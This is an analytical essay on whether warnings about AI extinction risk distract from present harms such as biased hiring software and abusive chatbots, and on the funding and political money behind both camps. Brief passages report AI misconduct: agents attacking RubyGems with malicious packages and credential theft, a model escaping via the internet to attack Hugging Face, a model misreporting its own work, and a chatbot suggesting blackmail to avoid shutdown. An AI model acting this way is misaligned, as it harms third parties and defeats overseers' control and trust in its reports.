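In the months after the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, many critics said that talk of extinction drew attention from present harms. VentureBeat reported that Timnit Gebru compared the constant warnings to a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website with so much traffic that ordinary visitors can't reach it. Meredith Whittaker, president of the Signal Foundation, called them a ghost story that hijacked attention from the problem regulation has to solve. Deborah Raji, who studies how to audit algorithms, said the warnings distracted people from problems they could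 start working on immediately. Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argued in Scientific American for focusing on real harm over "end-of-humanity hype". According to Swoboda and colleagues, an editorial in Nature added that doomsday talk encourages countries to race each other and lets a small group of technology executives dominate the debate about regulation.

In 2025 AlgorithmWatch argued that the conflict is hard to avoid. Loi and colleagues accept that work on present harms and work on long-term safety could in theory inform each other. But because longtermists give future people so much weight in their calculation, they conclude that one way of thinking "is designed to override the other". This fairly describes a strict longtermist's priorities, but most voters and legislators don't do that calculation, so whether talk of extinction changes what they do is a separate question.

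Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, goes further and claims that the constant focus on the end of the world has made things worse. He had argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that people who warned that AGI was near gave AI companies free publicity and helped persuade the White House that language models were critical to the nation's survival. The government, he wrote, then pushed unreliable models into military use. If Marcus is right, the warnings helped to cause present harms as well as hide them. But officials could have got the same idea from the companies' sales pitches or from using ChatGPT. Swoboda and colleagues note that investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, and think the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear.

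### Three present harms

Hiring software can discriminate. In 2024 Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington put different names on more than 500 real résumés and had three language models rank them for jobs. The models preferred names common among white Americans in 85 per cent of the comparisons and names common among Black Americans in 9 per cent. Because the study tested models and did not examine employers' records, it does not show how many people have lost a job because of such software.

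AI has also made sexual abuse imagery much easier to produce. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds such material and gets it taken down, counted 3,440 AI-generated videos of child sexual abuse in 2025, up from 13 the year before. Better detection may explain some of the increase, but it could hardly explain all of it.

Chatbots can harm people who confide in them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) describes an analysis of 35,390 conversation excerpts that users of Replika, a companion chatbot, had shared online. The analysis found harassment, verbal abuse and content about self-harm, some of which the chatbot had introduced. Users chose which excerpts to share, so the analysis can't show how common such content is. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations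 with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, or about 1.2 million people if it had 800 million weekly users. Most of them were probably in trouble before they opened ChatGPT, but a bad answer could increase the risk to them.

Talk of extinction could draw attention from present harms by making the public less concerned about them, or by taking up news coverage, legislators' time or research money. It could also change whom journalists and officials treat as experts.

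### Public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested whether reading about extinction makes people worry less about present harms. It reports three online experiments, run in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines with short lead texts about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about present harms or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so differences in writing wouldn't affect the answers.

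Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were within ten years and how large their impact would be. The stories about extinction raised the rating of AI's ability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. The rating of its ability to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, although the smaller rise could be due to chance, given how many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi were testing. Even people who had just read about extinction thought present harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

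One result did suggest distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests. In the third, such readers rated it 0.11 points higher, with a margin of error of about 0.3 points, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. The average of the two results is a fall of about 0.16 points. Extinction stories probably reduce this kind of concern only slightly, if at all.

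This is good evidence that people can worry about both, but weaker evidence about what they would do if they had to choose, because respondents can give everything on a rating scale a high score. The control group read nothing, whereas on a real front page a story about extinction takes the place of another story. The participants also saw the headlines only once, while Gebru was complaining about constant coverage.

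*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites the experiments as proof that the claim about distraction "simply is not true". Hoes herself was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

Stories about extinction may not be persuasive enough to draw much attention from present harms. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages about AI on 1,063 people. Messages about jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them, and messages about existential risk had the least in every demographic group. Existential safety campaigners who want voters to support stricter rules for AI companies may therefore achieve more by spending their time talking about children's safety than about extinction.

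### News coverage

Coverage of extinction need not reduce coverage of AI's present harms, because newspapers can run more stories about AI and fewer about other subjects. Suppose they run 100 stories about AI in a month, five about extinction and 95 about present harms. After a scare they run 300, of which 100 are about extinction and 200 about present harms. The share about present harms falls from 95 to 67 per cent, which a critic could fairly complain about, but the number of those stories more than doubles.

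The available evidence comes from Google searches, which are only a rough guide to news coverage. In late 2023, an AI governance researcher whose work is closer to existential safety than to AI ethics compared searches before and after extinction risk from AI became a major news story that spring. Searches for AI ethics rose by 1.0 standard deviations (a measure of how much search numbers usually vary) and searches for copyright by 1.3, while searches for lethal autonomous weapons fell by 0.5.

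Interest in AI generally was growing at the time, so the researcher also tried to separate its effect from that of interest in extinction. For ten of 14 topics, the effect of interest in extinction was too small to distinguish from zero. It seemed to increase searches for Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased software. It seemed to reduce searches for copyright and, slightly, for AI ethics, though the researcher mentioned only copyright as a possible exception to the claim that attention to present harms had not suffered. All these estimates depend on the assumption that nothing else affected both kinds of search, which the researcher admits is unrealistic.

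Critics of extinction talk also gained Twitter followers faster during and after the wave of coverage. But Bender and Whittaker were in the news partly for arguing about extinction, so some of their new followers may have learned little about hiring software. Arguing about extinction also takes up the critics' time. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, told VentureBeat that he had been tempted to reply to the 2023 statement but decided to keep working on the things that mattered to him.

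The search data are weak evidence against the idea that present harms lost attention overall in 2023, but they don't show whether editors would have run more stories about bias or fraud if nobody had mentioned extinction.

### Legislation

Policymakers kept working on present harms after extinction became a popular subject. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as the most powerful models. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League and had warned that talk of hypothetical harms shifts legislative attention, called the order "quite comprehensive".

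The British government's AI Safety Summit, a few days later, is better evidence for the critics. Three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said existing international bodies and national governments were better placed to deal with bias and misinformation. This is a reasonable division of labour if they do the work, but extinction took up most of the time at the summit.

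California offers a better test, because the same legislature and governor dealt with both kinds of risk. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. In September 2025 he signed a narrower law that makes large developers publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Two weeks later he signed a law requiring companies that offer companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. The deepfake bills became law first, whereas we would expect bills on catastrophe to pass more easily if concern about extinction were crowding out present harms there.

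Other American laws followed the same pattern. The federal Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images, including deepfakes, without the consent of the person shown, and required platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a victim's request. Since January 2026, Illinois has barred employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against job applicants and workers.

These laws are good evidence against the claim that legislators ignore present harms because they are busy with extinction. They are weaker evidence against a smaller effect, since legislators might have passed more laws, or stricter ones, without the distraction. Opposition to regulation is another possible obstacle. When President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, he ended both its provisions on bias and its reporting rules for the most powerful models. In that case, people worried about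 present harms and people worried about extinction both lost to opponents of regulation.

### Research money

Foundations kept funding AI ethics groups after the extinction statement. The table compares grants that three of these groups received from the same foundation before and after the start of 2023, with each grant's amount spread evenly over its length.

| Recipient | Foundation | 2021 grant, per year | 2023 grant, per year |
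|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic Justice League | Ford | $114,000 | $443,000 |
| Distributed AI Research Institute | Ford | $333,000 | $550,000 |
| AI for the People | MacArthur | $100,000 | $175,000 |

Funding for the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru founded, is less clear than it looks in the table. MacArthur had also given it a two-year grant of $1 million in 2021, and the researcher who compared the searches listed no renewal by late 2023. Foundations can take many months to decide on a grant, so they may have decided on some of the grants in the last column before the extinction statement.

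Later commitments were much larger. In November 2023, ten American foundations announced that they would spend more than $200 million on AI's present effects. In October 2025, ten foundations, including MacArthur and Ford, launched Humanity AI, a $500 million fund for work on AI in areas such as democracy, education and jobs. They plan to spend the money over five years, or about $100 million a year.

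Critics can accept these figures and still say the balance is wrong. In 2025, philanthropists gave the field about five times Humanity AI's yearly budget, and they expect to give about 18 times that budget in 2026. The gap between individual groups can be even wider. Epoch AI's recent grant from Coefficient is worth about $23 million a year, roughly 50 times the Algorithmic Justice League's grant from Ford.

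However, an unequal split doesn't show that one side took money from the other. Ford and MacArthur were never likely to pay for alignment research, and many of Coefficient's donors would probably have given to global health or biosecurity if they had not given to AI safety. Displacement is more likely where a single budget has to fund both kinds of work, as in a government research council or a university department, but the figures on foundations don't include those budgets.

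Anyone who wants to move money from extinction risk to present harms also has to show that it would do more good there. A $1 million audit that stopped biased software from wrongly rejecting 10,000 job applicants would cost $100 per applicant. That could be an excellent use of money, but whether it is better than saving 200 lives through a health charity, or than a tiny cut in the risk of extinction, depends on how bad each outcome is. If the two sides agreed about the size of the risks, they would have much less reason to argue about distraction.

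### Who counts as an expert

Critics also say that extinction talk changes whom people listen to. Bender, quoted in Prospect, complains that critics of the industry end up in the "sceptics box". In *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, Ball (2026) argues that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators on AI. Mark Riedl told VentureBeat that the people drowned out often come from marginalised communities and have experienced the harms at first or second hand.

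In discussing the coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation, Marcus defends him against personal attacks and thinks he was in a position to report what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe. But some of Coxon's claims were outside his expertise, and Marcus complains that the media rarely separate such claims from those a person is qualified to make. An engineer who trains language models may know little, for instance, about how a welfare office uses software.

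AlgorithmWatch is more worried about access to politicians. A fellowship programme run by Open Philanthropy placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of the four senators who led the Senate's work on AI policy. This shows that the field's money can put advisers close to powerful politicians, but not that the adviser changed what the senators discussed. Of the nine forums the senators held, one was about long-term risks and doomsday scenarios, while others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

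Swoboda and colleagues reply that academics, politicians and charities also signed the extinction statement, and that technology executives dominated policy debates long before it. One of the seven authors works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extinction risk, but the argument doesn't depend on trusting the authors. It leaves Bender's complaint largely unanswered, because we can't tell from a list of signatories whom television producers call. Researchers could compare who appears in news reports and at hearings before and after a scare like the one in September 2026.

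Freire and colleagues similarly think Hoes and Gilardi's experiments are evidence against the idea that talk of extinction distracts individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise, regulators' attention and political priorities. They also cite an argument that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. This is a plausible explanation of how institutions could overlook harms that the public still cares about, but it needs the same kind of evidence as the claim it supports.

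### The alarm of autumn 2026

Coxon's resignation exposed the public to far more talk of extinction than five headlines in an experiment. The pollster David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz (writing as thezvi), found that AI's importance to voters rose as much in one week as it had in the previous year, but it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime. In the same poll, 80 per cent of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within five to ten years, and 64 per cent thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival.

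At the height of the alarm, more people in the poll expected job losses than a threat to survival, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's results. The poll can't show whether concern about jobs would have been higher without the alarm. But it suggests that a scare about extinction can make voters care more about AI in general, which may also help people campaigning on present harms.

The alarm also gave critics a reason to write about those harms. Marcus published his reply two days after Coxon resigned, and Ball's article appeared four days later. By the end of the month, Jacobin's *AI Destruction Isn’t Hypothetical. It’s Already Here* (2026) had argued that exaggerating AI's abilities encourages armies and hospitals to use it before it is ready. In October, Arc Digital accepted that existential risk deserves some attention, but called apocalyptic fantasies a useful distraction for anyone who opposes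 proven ways of regulating technology. Articles like these might not have appeared without the alarm, though the writers had to use some of their space to argue about the apocalypse.

The incidents behind the alarm are hard to classify as either present harms or signs of existential risk. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* reports that OpenAI's agents also attacked RubyGems, a library of code that much of the software industry uses. According to the researchers who discovered the attack, the agents uploaded some 2,000 malicious packages and tried to steal passwords and other credentials, although OpenAI called their actions benign. The attack was a present harm to the people who run RubyGems, and for people who fear a takeover it was also evidence that companies can't control their agents. The essay calls for fear and aggressive regulation, but The Nation also published the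 complaint that talk of extinction overlooks Lavender's victims in Gaza.

### Can one effort reduce both kinds of risk?

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, argue that AI's present effects could make an existential catastrophe more likely even if nobody ever builds AGI. They use the idea of a risk factor, something that would not destroy humanity itself but makes other dangers worse or harder to deal with. A war between great powers is the usual example, because it could lead countries to use nuclear weapons or develop new biological ones.

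Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that AI could be a risk factor in several ways. If the United States and China believe they are in an AI arms race, they may neglect safety, build autonomous weapons and find it harder to cooperate on anything else. Large technology companies can become powerful enough to resist regulation, as when Facebook blocked Australian news during a dispute over a proposed law requiring it to pay publishers. AI surveillance gives governments more power over their citizens. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen don't estimate how much any of these effects adds to the risk.

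AlgorithmWatch describes a similar chain, in which human rights violations weaken democracy, weak democracies fail to cooperate, and humanity can't respond to an existential threat. This is in tension with its claim that a longtermist can't treat present harms as comparably important, because if the chain is a likely route to catastrophe, a longtermist has a strong reason to protect human rights. But that reason would depend on effects in the distant future, while AlgorithmWatch wants governments to protect rights because people have them now.

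*Big bang, low bar* (Price, 2024) criticises the Nature editorial for asking people to stop discussing one kind of risk. Price argues that the worse a possible disaster is, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. Commercial aviation has about one serious accident per 10 million flights, and nobody should accept a higher chance than that of human extinction. This is a good argument against dismissing existential risk, but it doesn't show how a government should divide its budget. Price also argues that decisions about AI today may limit later choices, so the same institutions should handle both kinds of risk.

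Some rules would help with both present harms and extinction risk. Alexander Turner, whose theorem about power-seeking was discussed earlier, sent a statement to a Senate hearing on rogue AI in the autumn of 2026. He called for whistleblower protection, rapid incident reporting and real liability for AI developers. An observer quoted by Mowshowitz thought every senator there wanted stricter liability. Stricter liability could help a family suing over a chatbot's advice as much as a company whose systems an AI agent had broken into. Outside auditors could also test whether a model shows racial bias and whether it will help with bioweapons, although each test would require different skills.

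Other rules force a choice between reducing present harms and reducing the risk of extinction. Many researchers who study present harms want companies to release their models openly so that outsiders can examine them, whereas people who fear bioweapons often want to restrict release, because nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing bias and toxic language from training data, which might do little to prevent an AI takeover. Laws that apply only to the most powerful models can also miss present harms, since a small company's hiring software may reject thousands of people yet be far too weak for the law to cover.

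## Whose interests the emphasis on extinction serves

People who disagree about rules for AI also disagree about who gains from talk of extinction. Some critics say the warnings advertise AI, others say they help the largest companies get the rules they want, and others say a few rich donors paid for what looks like a consensus. These charges partly conflict, since a company that used warnings of extinction to sell its products would not want donors to frighten voters into restricting them.

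### Do the warnings sell AI?

The science writer Philip Ball makes a moderate version of the marketing charge in his article for The New World and his Prospect essay. He suggests that alarm might become "a kind of salesmanship", because a technology that could end civilisation must be very powerful. In Prospect he adds that people who promise wonders from AI and people who predict doom both proclaim its power. But he does not think the warnings are purely cynical, and he believes that Coxon and Hubinger meant what they said.

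Ball also thinks that the usual way of describing AI's failures protects companies from blame. News reports said a model had "gone rogue" in the attack on Hugging Face. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell points out that OpenAI had turned off the safeguards that normally prevent hacking and had accidentally left the model a route to the internet. Her correction is fair, but talk of rogue agents has not stopped the authorities from investigating OpenAI. According to thezvi, California's attorney general has subpoenaed the company over the attack, and the Federal Trade Commission is investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic.

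Alex Kantrowitz replies in Big Technology that warnings of extinction are terrible marketing. Politicians responded with calls for hearings and pauses, just when both companies needed rapid growth to justify their valuations before going public. OpenAI also gave up sales when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which is hard to explain if its concern about safety is only for show. However, a model that misreports its own work is a poor product even if it isn't dangerous, so OpenAI may have had a commercial reason to shelve it.

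The warnings may have cost less than Kantrowitz expected. Two months after Coxon resigned, Anthropic still went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, although nobody knows what investors would have paid if he had kept quiet.

Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi, argues that companies running a marketing campaign would not discourage their employees from talking about extinction, and that their most worried employees would not have to resign to speak. Robert O'Callahan, for example, left Google because his team was designing chips to make AI faster and he thought AI was already progressing too fast. This makes it very unlikely that Coxon's resignation was a publicity stunt. Coxon denied that it was, as MacInnes reports in *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'*, but he would have denied it either way.

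The argument is weaker when applied to executives. A chief executive could stop employees from calling the company reckless while telling customers that its models are powerful enough to be dangerous. The claim about danger might help sales even though the accusation of recklessness would hurt them. Researchers could test this by showing the claim about danger to some business customers and not to others, then comparing how much each group would pay.

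### Rules that favour the largest companies

Nicolas Kayser-Bril, AlgorithmWatch's head of journalism, thinks AI companies use the threat of extinction to avoid regulation. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares them with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to respond to evidence of harm by asking for more research. He argues that the AI companies' approach is new because they point to enormous future dangers, which makes present harms seem small, and claim that only they can control what they have built.

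His evidence is mostly the order of events. In March 2023 Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models, but none of them stopped developing them. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules that AI companies had designed. A few months later she pushed to weaken much of the European Union's AI Act.

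These events fit his theory, but they also fit ordinary lobbying about costs and competitiveness. An executive who wants every company to stop may also not want to stop alone. Kayser-Bril notes that the nuclear industry always played down the danger of a catastrophe, which he takes as evidence of how unusual the AI companies' strategy is. But the nuclear industry had long experience of regulators, so its choice is also a reason to doubt that talking about catastrophe is good for business.

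Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Large companies can gain from strict rules because complying often costs every company about the same. A $10 million safety audit would take 0.02 per cent of annual revenue at a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 20 per cent at a start-up with revenue of $50 million. A law can avoid this by exempting small companies. California's law of September 2025 places its main duties on developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue, so it does little to protect them from small competitors.

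The companies' behaviour is a better test of the charge. Anthropic endorsed the California law and gave $20 million to Public First, a political group that supports candidates who want stricter rules. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is a major donor to the rival network Leading the Future. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes the industry's political committees as trying to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them. Leading the Future's targets included Alex Bores, who wrote New York's law on the most capable models.

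If such laws mainly protected large developers, OpenAI's president would have little reason to fund a campaign against a legislator who wrote one. The charge therefore does not describe the whole industry in 2025 and 2026, but it fits Anthropic better. Anthropic had been publishing its safety policy for two years before California required large developers to do so, and the law placed little burden on it.

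The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026) reports that political committees with money from Meta, OpenAI and Trump's allies in the technology industry also accuse safety advocates of promoting regulation that favours Anthropic. Anthropic answers that governing AI well requires more scrutiny of every AI company, including itself. Both could be right. A company with stricter safety practices may support regulation because it will hurt less careful competitors, and the regulation may still prevent harm.

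A more worrying form of capture would weaken laws on present harms. According to UA.News' *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, the committees disagree mainly about whether Congress should pass a single AI law that overrides state laws. If it overrode state laws, a weak federal law on catastrophic risk could remove protections against biased hiring software or dangerous companion chatbots, which would greatly benefit AI companies. Critics therefore have good reason to check which state laws a federal bill would override, but not to oppose every rule about extreme risks.

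Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel to Congress. He co-wrote a 2024 Colorado law against discrimination by AI, so the group's support for him is some evidence that it doesn't want voters to forget about present harms.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, made the broadest charge against the field's donors in November 2025. Roytburg (2025) reports in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* that Sacks accused a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of using $1 billion from effective altruist billionaires to turn Americans against AI. Sacks cited a poll in which 83 per cent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 per cent in the United States.

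Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential to speed up science and economic growth but also poses unprecedented risks, and that it supports "thoughtful nonpartisan work" to manage them. The reply does not address whether the funder's money has changed what other people believe.

Sacks's poll does not show that either, because China and the United States differ in press freedom, economic growth and much else. Americans' specific worries are better evidence, and they count against him. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Fortune that most people are afraid of cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers that billionaires talk about. The Seismic Foundation, which itself works on AI safety, found that the public ranked existential risk lowest among possible concerns about AI. Since the public ranks it last, a campaign about extinction is unlikely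 to be the main reason Americans distrust AI.

Sacks has a stronger case about institutions. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that wealthy donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. This helped people who shared the donors' concern find work in AI companies, universities, think tanks and the federal government. In 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy had "effectively created" the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which was funding fellows who worked on AI for Democratic senators.

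Donors can make a view look more widely held than it is without anyone lying or changing their mind. Suppose 100 out of 200 researchers worry about extinction, and a donor who shares the worry pays 40 of those 100 to set up institutes. A journalist who calls the institutes will reach only worried researchers, although researchers as a whole are evenly split.

For this reason, the AI Impacts surveys are better evidence of what researchers think than agreement among the field's own organisations. Open Philanthropy has funded AI Impacts, but the surveys go to AI researchers in general, most of whom don't depend on the field's donors.

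A dominant funder can also affect which ideas researchers pursue. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an unsigned newsletter article from itbb, quotes the founder of Coordinal Research, a small safety organisation, describing the field as having "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". He is not a neutral source, because Coefficient had rejected his request for $1 million, but Coefficient itself has publicly appealed for more funders to support AI safety.

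### Paying for journalists and videos

In autumn 2025 NBC News revealed that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. OpenAI complained to NBC about who had paid the reporter, not about the facts in the story. As Tani reported in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms* (2025), the money came from the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which is partly funded by the Future of Life Institute, one of the groups in the story. NBC then added a note about the connection.

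Tarbell pays early-career journalists to work at news organisations for several months, and its fellows have joined Time, Bloomberg and The Verge. Civic Tech Field Guide's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism* lists Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Tarbell's other donors. Tarbell says it never directs coverage, and Coefficient says it has no part in coverage decisions. Tani found that the fellows had produced scoops and that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of Anthropic, which is evidence that donors do not dictate the stories.

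Donors can influence the news by paying for more AI reporters than editors would have hired, even if they never interfere with a story. The Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue* reports that the Tarbell fellowship grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025. NBC took on its fellow a month before announcing major layoffs. Readers may well benefit from the extra reporting, but donors still helped choose its subject.

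AI companies give money to newsrooms too. Axios' *OpenAI, Microsoft fund $10M Lenfest Institute AI local news project* (2024) also mentions more than $5 million from OpenAI for the American Journalism Project, which supports local news. The Lenfest programme pays for engineers and software rather than reporters who cover AI, so the conflict of interest is less direct. But an editor who depends on the money still has a reason not to annoy OpenAI.

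Safety groups have also started paying people who make videos. All the videos on the British nonprofit ControlAI's own YouTube channel in 2025 and 2026 got just over 8,000 views combined, but one paid collaboration got 1.6 million. The Future of Life Institute has funded 30 media projects, and its application form mentions a budget of $100,000 a month. An eight-week fellowship in Berkeley required creators to devote 60 per cent of their content to AI's effects on society, which could mean job losses as well as catastrophe.

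Video creators do not always agree with the groups that sponsor them. Hank Green's science channel ran an episode sponsored by ControlAI, but he told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking it's "silly" to expect AI to kill us. The desire for viewers may distort videos more than sponsors do. Drew Spartz made a video about an experiment in which a chatbot suggested blackmail to avoid being shut down. Few people watched it until he changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", after which it reached 10 million views.

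The AI industry's allies also pay creators. According to Wired, as quoted by Pixel Envy, marketing agencies offered influencers deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video that presents China's progress in AI as a threat to Americans. The client was Build American AI, the nonprofit arm of Leading the Future. The Future of Life Institute's monthly budget would buy 20 videos at that price.

### Funders with a stake in Anthropic

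Some of the field's main donors have a financial interest in one of the companies their grantees assess. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and Forbes India reported that his and Tuna's stake was worth about $500 million in November 2025. They had moved it into a nonprofit vehicle earlier that year to direct any profit to philanthropy and avoid any suspicion of a conflict of interest. The couple can no longer profit personally from the stake, but they will have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

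Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and joined the company in January 2025. The article by itbb found no evidence that his new job had influenced Coefficient's grants, but also found no mechanism to prevent this.

SaferAI, which scores companies on their safety practices, has a similar problem. Its main funder is Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, and an Anthropic researcher sits on its advisory board. SaferAI consistently ranks Anthropic first, but it has lowered the company's score three times, from 2.2 out of 5 to about 1.7, so it is not simply favouring a company its funder backed. Still, readers can't tell whether a more independent assessor would have lowered the score further.

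A stake in an AI company seems more likely to give donors a reason to understate the danger than to exaggerate it, though critics often assume the reverse. An investor in Anthropic would lose money if governments paused AI development, and could gain if they held competitors to standards that Anthropic already met. Such an investor has a motive to support moderate regulation and say little about a moratorium. Daniel Kokotajlo has a related worry, that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

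### The industry's political money

In his account of rich donors, Sacks leaves out those on his own side. Leading the Future says it raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026). Philanthropists gave four times as much to the whole field that year, mostly for work other than elections. Sacks has since launched his own super PAC, an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections.

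NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals for the two main networks in the November 2026 elections.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Main backers | Greg Brockman, Andreessen Horowitz | Anthropic, Dario Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal rules | Stricter regulation |
| Spending on the midterms | At least $54m | Over $63m, by its own count |
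| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $8m against him | $15m for him |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races undecided | 10 of 17 |

Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting Bores as Leading the Future spent against him, and he still lost. The last row is a poor measure of influence, because Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would have won anyway.

These totals also leave out personal donations. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) puts the contributions of Marc Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz at $116 million and those of Brockman and his wife at $50 million, mostly to help Republicans. Those donors care about more than AI, so we can't count all that money as spending on AI policy.

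The industry's money seems to have lost some influence as voters turned against AI. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) found from election records that only 5 per cent of the AI committees' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'* reports that in September Brockman backed out of giving Leading the Future another $25 million.

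Both sides can hide where their money comes from, since neither Public First nor Build American AI has to name its donors. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), a summary of Sledge's findings, says Leading the Future routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### When a motive is evidence

A person can have a selfish reason to say something true. Adelstein makes this point in response to Sacks's charge, saying that rich people's agreement that a risk is serious "isn't an argument against it". Readers who can check the evidence themselves don't need to know who paid for it. For example, letters from OpenAI's lawyers would show whether the company threatened those nonprofits, regardless of who paid the reporter.

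But readers often have to rely on testimony. Suppose someone who works at an AI company warns that an unreleased model is dangerous, and we would otherwise give that a 10 per cent chance. If employees would give such a warning 80 per cent of the time when a model was dangerous and 8 per cent of the time when it wasn't, the warning should raise our estimate to about 53 per cent. If book deals and speaking fees raised the second figure to 40 per cent, the warning should raise our estimate to only about 18 per cent. If employees were equally likely to give the warning either way, our estimate should stay at 10 per cent.

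In this example, the motive can make the testimony worthless, but it can't lower our estimate below 10 per cent. Critics who show that a warning is self-serving therefore give us a reason to ignore it, but not to think the danger is smaller than we previously thought. The same applies to reassurance. An investor in AI who says the risk is negligible would probably say so whether or not it was true, so we should give the claim very little weight.

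Coxon's warning contained both kinds of claim. Outsiders can't easily check what his colleagues believe, so his motives matter on that claim, and giving up his job makes him more credible. But others could also observe the danger itself. When CNN asked him how AI could cause extinction, he pointed to the attack on Hugging Face, which Ball says required no inside knowledge. Readers can judge that argument without deciding whether to trust Coxon.

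### What people should disclose

News organisations already have disclosure rules that would help. The Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy* says the Center discloses the relationship whenever a story mentions one of its funders, and publishes the names of people who give $250 or more. The Future of Life Institute paid Tarbell, not NBC, so a rule like this would have required a note on NBC's story from the start only if it also covered indirect funding.

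Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* follows an Institute for Nonprofit News standard that keeps donors out of coverage decisions and gives them no right to review stories. This prevents a donor from changing an article, but a donor can still pay for a reporter to cover one subject instead of another. Newsrooms could deal with that by publishing how many of their AI reporters have outside funding and from whom. Video makers could say on screen who paid them and whether the sponsor approved the script.

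Organisations that assess AI companies should disclose more, including their funders' investments in those companies and any company employees who advise them. SaferAI publishes no policy on conflicts of interest. Grantmakers could publish their staff's financial and family ties to AI companies and say who stays out of which decisions. Political groups on both sides could name the people behind their nonprofits.

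Disclosure can also mislead, because readers may dismiss accurate work if they dislike a donor, and a list of donors doesn't show how much difference the money made. Nor can disclosure remove an assessor's dependence on the company it assesses. METR avoids relying on any single donor, but it can test unreleased models only when companies agree. A legal right of access would do more for its independence than further disclosure, because METR could then publish a damning report without risking its access to the next model.
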